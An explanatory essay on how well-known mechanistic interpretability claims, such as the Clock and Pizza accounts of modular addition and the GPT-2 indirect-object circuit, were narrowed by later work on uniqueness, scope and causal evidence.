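# How well-known interpretability claims were narrowed, and what that predicts about new results

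## What does an interpretability claim assert, and how can it shrink?

Interpretability research studies how artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, turn inputs into outputs. People design a network's training process, but the network acquires its skills through training, and in almost all cases nobody knows how the finished network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one main approach, reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. When a test fails, they revise either the division into parts or the proposal.

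In recent years, researchers have re-examined several of interpretability's best-known explanations and found that less of each one holds than readers had concluded from the original papers, though a weaker version was often still correct. Explaining how this happens requires terms for the parts of a network, the tools for examining them, and what a researcher claims by writing that a part "performs" a task.

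### The parts of a network

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, each layer adding to the output of the layers before it. An activation is the set of numbers at some point inside the network while it processes an input, such as the list at the word "Needle" after layer 12 when the input is a sentence about the Space Needle.

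Within each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, some in very simple patterns. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examines "1-back" heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. With the help of such a head, an induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what came after it, so a model given "ABABA" predicts "B".

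A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers. If activations lie further along a direction when the text is more favourable, researchers may call it a sentiment direction. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that researchers take to represent a concept. They look for directions rather than single neurons because one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated concepts.

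A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field's methods, reproduces one from GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI language model. This circuit links attention heads and other blocks across many layers and completes "The official language of France is" with "French".

### The tools

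Researchers can observe a network as it runs or intervene on it. Probes and sparse autoencoders are methods for observing. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations. For example, a researcher could run a network on thousands of film reviews, record the activations at one layer, and train a classifier on them to separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. Training the probe does not change the network.

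A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, typically 16 to 128 times as large as the activation is long. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x is the activation, x̂ the reconstruction, a the list of feature strengths, and λ the weight of the penalty on strong or numerous features. Researchers label the features afterwards. If a feature raises the scores of the output tokens "Food" and "food", they call it a food feature.

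Ablation, activation patching and steering all interfere with a network. Ablation removes a component, or overwrites it with zeros or an average value, to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with causal tracing. The researcher runs the network on a sentence about the Space Needle and stores the activations, then runs it again with random noise added to the name, which lowers the probability of "Seattle". The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, restoring one stored activation each time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried something that the answer depended on.

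Steering adds a vector v to a model's activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A suitable v makes the model more polite or makes it refuse more requests.

Researchers test a whole circuit in a similar way. They ablate or patch everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit still reproduces. They call this measure faithfulness.

### What "this circuit performs task X" commits its author to

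A researcher who writes "this circuit performs task X" may mean only that one set of components in one model reproduced most of the model's answers on one set of test prompts. Taken at face value, the sentence also implies that the circuit is the only mechanism for X, that it performs X in other models and on other prompts, and that it causes the behaviour.

The usual evidence for uniqueness is weaker than the wording of claims implies. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which applies causal inference theory to interpretability, point out that a circuit-finding method shows only that there is some set of components S such that intervening on S changes the behaviour. Calling S *the* mechanism would also require showing that no other set does the same, apart from differences that do not matter. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence picks out one explanation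 or leaves several that fit equally well.

Different sets of features can reconstruct a network's activations equally well. An autoencoder's encoder translates activations into features, and its decoder translates them back. If training scores only reconstruction, one can scramble the features with any reversible transformation and undo it just before the decoder without changing the output or the training error. Each new feature is then a mixture of the old ones. The sparsity penalty in an SAE excludes many such mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues note that different sparse solutions can still score about equally well. A low training error therefore does not show which solution, if any, matches the network's own computation.

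Authors sometimes use "the circuit" only as a name for the circuit they found. Joshi and colleagues, who audited the wording of 50 interpretability papers, concede that their coding scheme cannot distinguish such a name from a claim, and readers often can't either.

Deciding how widely a claim applies is partly a sampling problem. Much of the detailed work uses small language models or toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial tasks so that researchers can study them completely. Trott treats each trained model as a single specimen with a particular architecture, starting parameters and training data, and asks which population it represents. The field has no clear principles for answering this. It is also unclear what it would mean for a second model to have "the same" circuit. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 1 of layer 3 in one model has no special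 relation to head 1 of layer 3 in another. Trott suggests that circuits might correspond in their function, their position in the network, when they appear during training, their connections to other components, or the region of weight space they occupy.

A finding can carry over to other models in one respect and not in another. Trott followed 1-back attention through the training of openly available Pythia language models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine copies of each size that started from different random parameters. In nearly all of the copies, the pattern emerged after roughly a thousand training steps, or about two billion tokens. Its position in the network varied a good deal more than its timing. Trott measured where the heads directed their attention, which does not establish what they do.

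Prompts also limit a claim's scope. Researchers define a circuit relative to a behaviour, a way of scoring that behaviour, and a contrast between intact and corrupted inputs. Zhang and colleagues warn that results often depend on these choices.

Verbs such as "performs", "computes" and "controls" make an interpretability claim causal. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the field's name, "mechanistic interpretability", to the idea of a causal mechanism and shows how the term has spread. Its narrow technical sense covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, while its broad technical sense covers any inspection of a model's internals. Some researchers want an even narrower sense, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, the induction head is an incomplete explanation because it leaves out how the network recognises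 "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "mechanistic" in a title whether the researchers intervened on the model.

### Pearl's causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs. The first, association, concerns whether A goes together with B. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, concerns a single case that has already happened, and whether B would have been different for that input if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

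Their example for association is a hypothetical probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of layer 12 to tell positive from negative text, which reaches 92% accuracy on examples it has not seen. This shows that sentiment can be read off layer 12, but not that the network's output depends on that information, still less that layer 12 computes it. The information may be present without any later layer using it, much as a person's accent may reveal their home town without affecting what they decide to say. Higher accuracy would still only measure what an outside classifier can extract. To test whether the network uses the information, someone would have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

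One example of an intervention is patching a single attention head. Suppose a prompt mentions Mary and John, and the model should complete it with "John". The researcher replaces the head's activation with the one from a version of the prompt in which the names are swapped, and the answer moves toward "Mary". This is causal evidence that the head affects the behaviour under the conditions of the test, and Zhang and colleagues call interventions of this type the gold standard for locating the parts responsible for a behaviour. But it doesn't show that the head is the mechanism. A component can be sufficient to shift an answer without being necessary for it, because other routes through the network may lead to the same answer.

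The counterfactual rung is the hardest to reach. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A counterfactual claim is about whether it would have said "Rome" on that occasion if layer 5 had held the activation it holds for "The Colosseum is in". A network, unlike a patient in a drug trial, can process the same input twice, so a researcher can patch in that activation and rerun the model. Joshi and colleagues argue that a patch also disturbs how the rest of the network processes the change, so one needs a model of how the internal variables depend on each other and of what to hold fixed. They leave open when patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual. Readers who think that rerunning the network is enough will judge fewer claims overstated than Joshi and colleagues do. Either way, an association does not establish what an intervention would do, and finding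 one sufficient component does not show that there is no other.

### Contraction and refutation

A claim contracts when its strong form fails but a weaker version holds, and it is refuted when no weaker version holds. Suppose one group reports that ablating ten attention heads destroys a model's ability to do some task. If a second group repeats the experiment, sees no drop in performance, and traces the first result to a programming error, the claim is refuted. If the second group reproduces the drop but finds that it disappears in a larger model, the claim has contracted, because the original measurement holds but the general conclusion doesn't.

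The first test of whether a claim was narrowed or refuted is whether the original experiment still gives the same result under the same conditions. Passing this test is not quite enough, because the part of the claim that survives may be trivial. For example, "ablating these heads lowers accuracy" may be true of almost any ten heads in a small network. If ablating randomly chosen components would lower accuracy as much, the surviving statement is true but gives no information about the circuit, and it would be more accurate to call the claim refuted.

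A result can still be useful after the claim about it is narrowed. A steering vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can still be used to control its behaviour even if the vector does not match anything the network itself uses to arrive at a refusal. But there is then no longer the same reason to expect the vector to work elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues argue, against researchers who would judge interpretability by practical success alone, that in safety-critical uses one has to know why something works in order to know when it will stop working.

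### How the sample sentence shrinks

In the invented example that follows, task X is naming a country's official language, and the circuit is ten attention heads in a small language model.

The claim can lose its uniqueness. Another group might start its search from a different point and find ten heads that reproduce the model's answers equally well, with only two of them among the original ten. The claim then narrows to "this circuit is one of several that can perform X".

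A claim can lose scope. Suppose a circuit reproduces nearly all of a model's answers on prompts such as "The official language of France is", but only half of them when the prompt is worded "What do people speak in France?", and nobody can find a counterpart in a model ten times the size. The claim then narrows to "in this model, on prompts of this form, this circuit performs X".

The claim can also lose its causal force. Suppose the evidence was a probe that read the right language off the activations of the ten heads. If someone ablates the heads and the model still answers "French", the most one can say is "the information that X requires can be read off these components".

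A single claim can be narrowed in all of these ways. "This circuit performs task X" might then become "in this small model, on this kind of prompt, these are some of the components from which one can read the information needed for X". The narrower claim may be true, but it is much weaker than the original.

The same evidence can also fit more than one route. If the model still answers "French" without the ten heads, the heads may have played no part in the answer, which is a causal failure. Or they may have produced the answer while a second circuit could produce it in their absence, in which case only the claim of uniqueness fails. To separate the two cases, the researcher can ablate both circuits together and then restore the original ten heads alone. If the answer disappears and then returns, the ten heads are sufficient for it.

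## How did one explanation of modular addition become several?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The task is well suited to testing whether a network's behavior has only one explanation, because researchers know every right answer in advance and can run a small network on every possible input. Still, they have revised their explanation of how networks do modular addition several times since 2023.

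In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted those pairs quickly but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. To explain it, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network added, and they wrote that they had fully reverse engineered its algorithm.

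### The Clock

The network places the numbers on a circle. For a modulus p, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers wind round the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of each input's angle and combines them with the school formulas for adding angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

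It then gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

For 8 + 6 (mod 12) with k = 1, each step is 30 degrees, as on a clock face. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

With a single frequency, the wrong answer 3 scores cos(30°) = 0.87, close to the correct answer 2, which scores 1. The network therefore adds up scores from several frequencies. At k = 5, neighbouring numbers lie 150 degrees apart, so 3 scores −0.87. Its two scores cancel, while the two scores for 2 add up to 2. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

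They had good evidence for this account. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the output scores with an error below 0.55%. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. Networks with other depths and prime moduli gave broadly similar results.

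These tests show that the network depends on a few waves and that its output scores have the predicted form. They provide less evidence about whether another procedure could produce nearly the same scores.

### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and found such a procedure by changing one part of the transformer. The angle formulas require the network to multiply one input by the other. Attention can do this because a head scales what it copies by a weight that depends on the input. With p = 59, Zhong and colleagues trained one ordinary transformer and one whose attention weights they fixed at a constant. The second network could only add its inputs and pass them to neurons that apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It still learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

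It used the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face of radius 1, the midpoint of 8 (at 240 degrees) and 6 (at 180 degrees) lies at 210 degrees, 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210 degrees gives 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The doubling matters because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints in opposite directions from the center. The sum 11 + 3 is also 2 (mod 12), but the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies at 30 degrees, opposite the midpoint of 8 and 6 at 210 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees (mod 360). Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, and Zhong and colleagues called the procedure the Pizza algorithm.

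A network can double an angle t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The approximation is crude. At 210 degrees it gives 0.37, where the exact value is 0.50. The trained networks used a more complicated combination of the same kind. The score for an answer c comes out as approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

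The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint between the two inputs, which depends on how far apart the inputs are.

When the inputs lie opposite each other, that distance is zero. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the pairs add up to 8 and 10. No other frequency fully fixes this on a twelve-hour face, because 1 and 7 stay opposite at odd frequencies, and at even frequencies the network can't distinguish the answers 8 and 2.

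With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, and a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually not at another. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed relied mainly on circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 10, the formula puts their midpoint 0.03 from the centre at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but 0.93 at frequency 17, so that circle can determine the answer. They tested how much the network depends on having several circles by deleting some. With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The ordinary transformer got all of them right with three.

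### How to tell a Clock from a Pizza

A good fit to one formula does not rule out the other. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the output scores, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula could have taken the 75% as imperfect confirmation of it.

Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for properties that differ between the algorithms. One is gradient symmetricity, the similarity between an output score's gradients with respect to the two inputs. Each gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in that input. In a Pizza, the score depends on the sum of the two input vectors, so it responds identically to a change in either. In a Clock, the inputs multiply each other, so the two responses generally differ. They averaged the similarity over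 many inputs and found 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the ordinary one, where 1 means the gradients are identical.

The other property, distance irrelevance, measures how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies across all pairs. A low value means that the difference between the inputs explains most of the variation, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer.

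These measures allowed Zhong and colleagues to sort large numbers of networks automatically. They varied the networks' width and a new parameter, the attention rate, which blends constant attention (0) with ordinary attention (1). Most networks were Pizzas below a certain attention rate and Clocks above it. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. Their explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, whose weights remain single numbers. Some networks fell in between, possibly because they run a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

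The result narrowed the claim without refuting it. Ordinary transformers like the one Nanda and colleagues studied still counted as Clocks by these measures, but a modest change in architecture produced a different algorithm.

Even together, the two algorithms accounted for only some of the networks. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if it passed a strict test of how closely its embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, followed pure waves. Of the networks that reached perfect accuracy, 34% of those with one layer passed, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these for later.

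### The dispute over group operations

While some researchers were finding a second algorithm for modular addition, others were disagreeing about a more general task, combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo p is one example. Another is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five items, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

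Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for combining two elements a and b of any group, including modular addition. The algorithm represents each element as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of their combination ab. For modular addition these matrices are rotations, which makes the Clock a special case. On this account, the network looks up the matrices of a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the matrix of c's inverse and adding up the diagonal. The sum is largest when c = ab.

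The fit varied by group. In four networks trained on addition modulo 113, the predicted scores explained 95 to 98% of the variance in the outputs. In one network trained on S5, they explained 59%, although the theory accounted for 99.9% of the variance in that network's embedding.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for S5 and for S6, the 720 reorderings of six items, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the input to each neuron's ReLU took only a few distinct values. These values corresponded to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the larger group that contains it. In S5, for example, the 24 reorderings that put a given item in a given position form a coset.

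In a typical neuron, the contributions of the two inputs cancel to zero exactly when the combined reordering belongs to one particular block. Otherwise the neuron can fire, and firing rules out that block. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of item and position hold is enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings, so no matrix multiplication is necessary.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks trained on S5. Removing every neuron that did not follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two. Swapping the embeddings of the two inputs reduced accuracy to 1%, as they had predicted. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which should make each neuron a cleaner detector, reduced the average error from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. They also searched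 for signs of matrix multiplication and found none, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, +1 or −1.

Cosets could still explain most of the evidence Chughtai and colleagues had gathered. A pattern that is constant on cosets consists of only certain representations, so a coset network will appear to specialise in those representations. Its output scores will also correlate with the predicted diagonal sums, because counting how many blocks two reorderings share gives numbers similar to those sums.

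*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then showed that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but neither had explained how the neurons work together. For S5, one of the representations uses matrices that act on four-dimensional space. That space contains five evenly spaced points that each matrix shuffles among themselves. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's input weights come from the position of one of these points along a fixed line after the reordering has moved it.

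Those weights are a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had seen. They are also the same for all reorderings that send the point to the same place. These reorderings form a coset, as Stander and colleagues had seen. Wu and colleagues proved that any pattern with both properties has this structure of shuffled points.

Their account also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another of the same dimension, which had been a puzzle. The common one needs a set of five points and so at least 25 neurons (one for each ordered pair of points), while the rare one needs ten points and at least 100 neurons.

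To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that takes a network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Trying every input always gives the true accuracy, so an explanation counts as successful only if it lets the program give a good guarantee with less work. They trained 100 networks on S5. The program based on the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The program based on shuffled points guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these departed from the proposed structure. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

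A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. Their other finding weakens the earlier evidence more. They repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have ruled out a wrong explanation, but passing them was only weak evidence for the coset explanation.

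### A common algorithm underneath

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the different accounts of modular addition describe the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows when a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

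The numbers modulo a prime do not divide into such sets. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate ones instead. A neuron tuned to one frequency fires for numbers that lie near each other on that frequency's circle. Neurons tuned to other frequencies fire for different sets, and the correct answer is the number that these sets have in common. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm.

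Part of this follows almost directly from the definitions. A cosine wave is positive on one continuous stretch of its circle, so any neuron whose input is a cosine of the right frequency will fire on such a neighbourhood. The account therefore depends on the finding that neurons behave like waves, which McCracken and colleagues checked in networks of several types and depths.

It also predicts that the number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with the modulus. Logarithmic curves closely fit measurements from Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention over a wide range of moduli. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, where the number of frequencies is about half the modulus.

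Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues had described it, does not arise in practice. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the inputs each group received from the attention layer. If attention had already added the angles, the activations for all pairs of inputs would lie on a circle. In both networks they filled a flat disc, which is what adding the two input vectors produces in a Pizza, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance. Intermediate activations in a network without attention, which received the two inputs side by side, formed a torus (the surface of a ring) instead, but its outputs were also close to a circle.

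Several hundred further networks showed the same resemblance between constant and ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had used, over every combination of inputs and answers. The values for the two kinds of transformer overlapped, so neither measure could always distinguish them. Ordinary attention still produced clearly less symmetric gradients on average, and a few neurons in those networks contained the kind of product term that a Clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention doing a small amount of multiplication. At least in this type of network, the sharp division into two algorithms has become a difference of degree.

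### What "the same algorithm" means

Whether the original claim survived depends on which version one tests. Nanda and colleagues wrote that attention and the layer of neurons after it together compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Zhong and colleagues defined the Clock by attention's multiplication, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked for a Clock that has already added the angles when attention finishes. The flat disc is strong evidence against that narrower Clock, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the network ends up with waves in a + b and scores answers with them. The 2023 evidence for that broader claim is largely intact.

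Researchers now often use "algorithm" in this looser sense. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) say that two networks learn the same algorithm if they share the wave-based computation, and they use "circuit" for the way the neurons carry it out. They trained networks without attention on addition modulo 31 and varied the training procedure. Every procedure that led to grokking produced the same algorithm by this definition, and their tests did not find a Pizza. However, the number of neurons doing the work varied. Standard training concentrated the work in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, the figure rose to about 254, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

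A claim can therefore fail at one level of description and hold at a more abstract one. The claim that networks add by multiplying sines and cosines in their attention layer has lost most of its support as a general statement, but the claim that they add by combining waves of a few frequencies has held up for the transformers in this line of work. Wu and colleagues found something similar for group operations, where the claim that networks use representations held up but the claim that they multiply matrices did not. In both cases, the claim that held up came from new experiments and explained why researchers had seen different things.

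The abstract statement may become too broad to be wrong, or people may repeat it without its exceptions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a two-dimensional circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues among the evidence, although most of the accurate networks in their experiments failed the test for circular embeddings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still summarises the work of Nanda and colleagues as recovering "the learned algorithm". Other models may also use the waves in a different procedure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, a large language model, adds in base 10 when it reasons about cyclic quantities such as hours.

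How much detail a claim needs depends on its purpose. Knowing that a network combines waves may be enough to predict that it will add correctly on unseen pairs. Predicting which sums will go wrong if someone deletes one of its circles requires knowing whether it behaves like a Pizza, because only then do the errors cluster around inputs that are nearly opposite. Predicting the effect of deleting neurons also requires knowing the circuit. Sager and colleagues found that networks that spread the work evenly coped better with the loss of random neurons, while concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, even though all of them ran the same algorithm by the researchers' definition.

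## Why do circuits found in language models turn out not to be unique?

Researchers could run the modular addition networks on every possible input, and still found more than one explanation that fitted. Language models are far too large for such a check. Finding a circuit that reproduces some behaviour shows that the circuit is sufficient, but does not rule out another circuit in the rest of the model that would pass the same test.

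### One sufficient circuit, or the only one

The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, express it as the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit reproduces. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a particular wrong token.

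faithfulness = 100% × (F_correct − F_wrong) / (M_correct − M_wrong)

The M terms are the full model's logits, and the F terms are the logits when only the circuit remains intact. At 100%, the gap between the two answers' logits is the same for the circuit as for the full model. Above 100%, the circuit's gap is larger, and below zero, the wrong answer has the higher logit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 11, a difference of 4. One researcher keeps ten heads, circuit A, and measures logits of 13 and 9.4. The difference is 3.6, so circuit A is 90% faithful. A colleague keeps ten other heads, none of them in circuit A, and measures a difference of 3.7, so this circuit B is 92.5% faithful. Both results are correct, and each shows that a sufficient circuit exists, but neither score shows whether there are others.

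*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model could have more than one faithful circuit. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and produces the answer when either of them does, each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation of the model should include both. To catch such cases, the paper proposes a stricter criterion called completeness: removing any set of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing alike.

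In the invented example, removing all of circuit A from itself leaves nothing, so the logit difference is about 0. Removing circuit A from the full model leaves circuit B, and the logit difference is perhaps 3.7. The gap between these results means that A is incomplete. But a thorough test has to try every subset of the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets.

### The indirect-object circuit

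Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for one behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Miller and colleagues call it the most studied circuit in any language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an example showing that GPT-5 can describe the circuit on request.

In this behaviour, the model supplies the name that completes a sentence. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the subject, and the right answer is the indirect object, Mary. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

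Wang and colleagues claimed that the circuit implements a simple procedure that solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they took its activation from a prompt with three unrelated names, substituted it only along the direct path to a chosen later part of the model, and measured how much the logit difference fell. They then repeated the search to find the heads that influence the ones they had already found.

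In this circuit, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads supply the same signal by a longer route. Previous token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the word after it, "went", and the induction heads attend to that word. Induction heads are known for predicting the next token, but here they mark a position.

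Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) at the last word, "to", attend to the second "John" and collect the signal. Their output makes three name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary". Two negative name mover heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that these two heads make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

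"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested the heads' separate roles. Passing 1,000 names through the copying part of each name mover put the input name among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the connections from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers shifted the name movers' attention back toward the first "John".

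To test the whole circuit, they replaced the activation of each head outside it with that head's average over sentences that contain three different names. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as grammar, but removes information about which name occurs twice. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Each head in the circuit also had some effect. After removing a suitable set of other heads, they found that removing that head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

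Completeness was harder to satisfy. When Wang and colleagues removed heads at random, or a whole class at a time, from both the circuit and the full model, the two still performed similarly. They then ran a search that picked heads one by one to make the performance of the two differ. It found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference of the intact model. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. With such sets removed, the full model could still do much of the task when the circuit couldn't, or the other way round. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit fails the most challenging tests.

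They also built a smaller circuit with about half the heads. Its logit difference was off from the full model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so by faithfulness alone it was at least as good. They preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one did worse when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads, but both circuits failed when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove.

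### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the clearest sign of a second route when they ablated all three name movers, the heads that wrote the answer, at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the ablation should have made the task impossible.

After the ablation, other heads took over the job. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest direct effect on the output backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. They suspect that this resilience comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it learns not to depend on any single part.

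The backup heads make ablation harder to interpret. Ablating the name movers caused only a small drop in performance, although they had the strongest positive effect on the answer in the intact model. An ablation measures how the network behaves after the remaining parts have adjusted, so a small drop doesn't show that the ablated component normally does little.

Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in the circuit, so their discovery did not contradict the published explanation. But it showed that the three name movers are only the model's usual way of producing the name, since other heads can produce it too.

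### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% depends on choices about how to ablate. Miller and colleagues list six, including whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, what to put in place of the original activation, and whether to ablate at every word or only at words where the circuit assigns the head no role. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they compared made the same choices.

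Miller and colleagues re-scored the indirect-object circuit under different combinations of ablation methods. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores. The closest match to the original hypothesis was to ablate connections only at the word positions the circuit specifies, and this gave a median score well over 100%. Scores fell when activations were replaced with those from another prompt instead of an average, and also when connections were ablated at every position.

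A circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage, but one can also take the percentage for each prompt and then average those. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on two prompts the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher figures on the real circuit.

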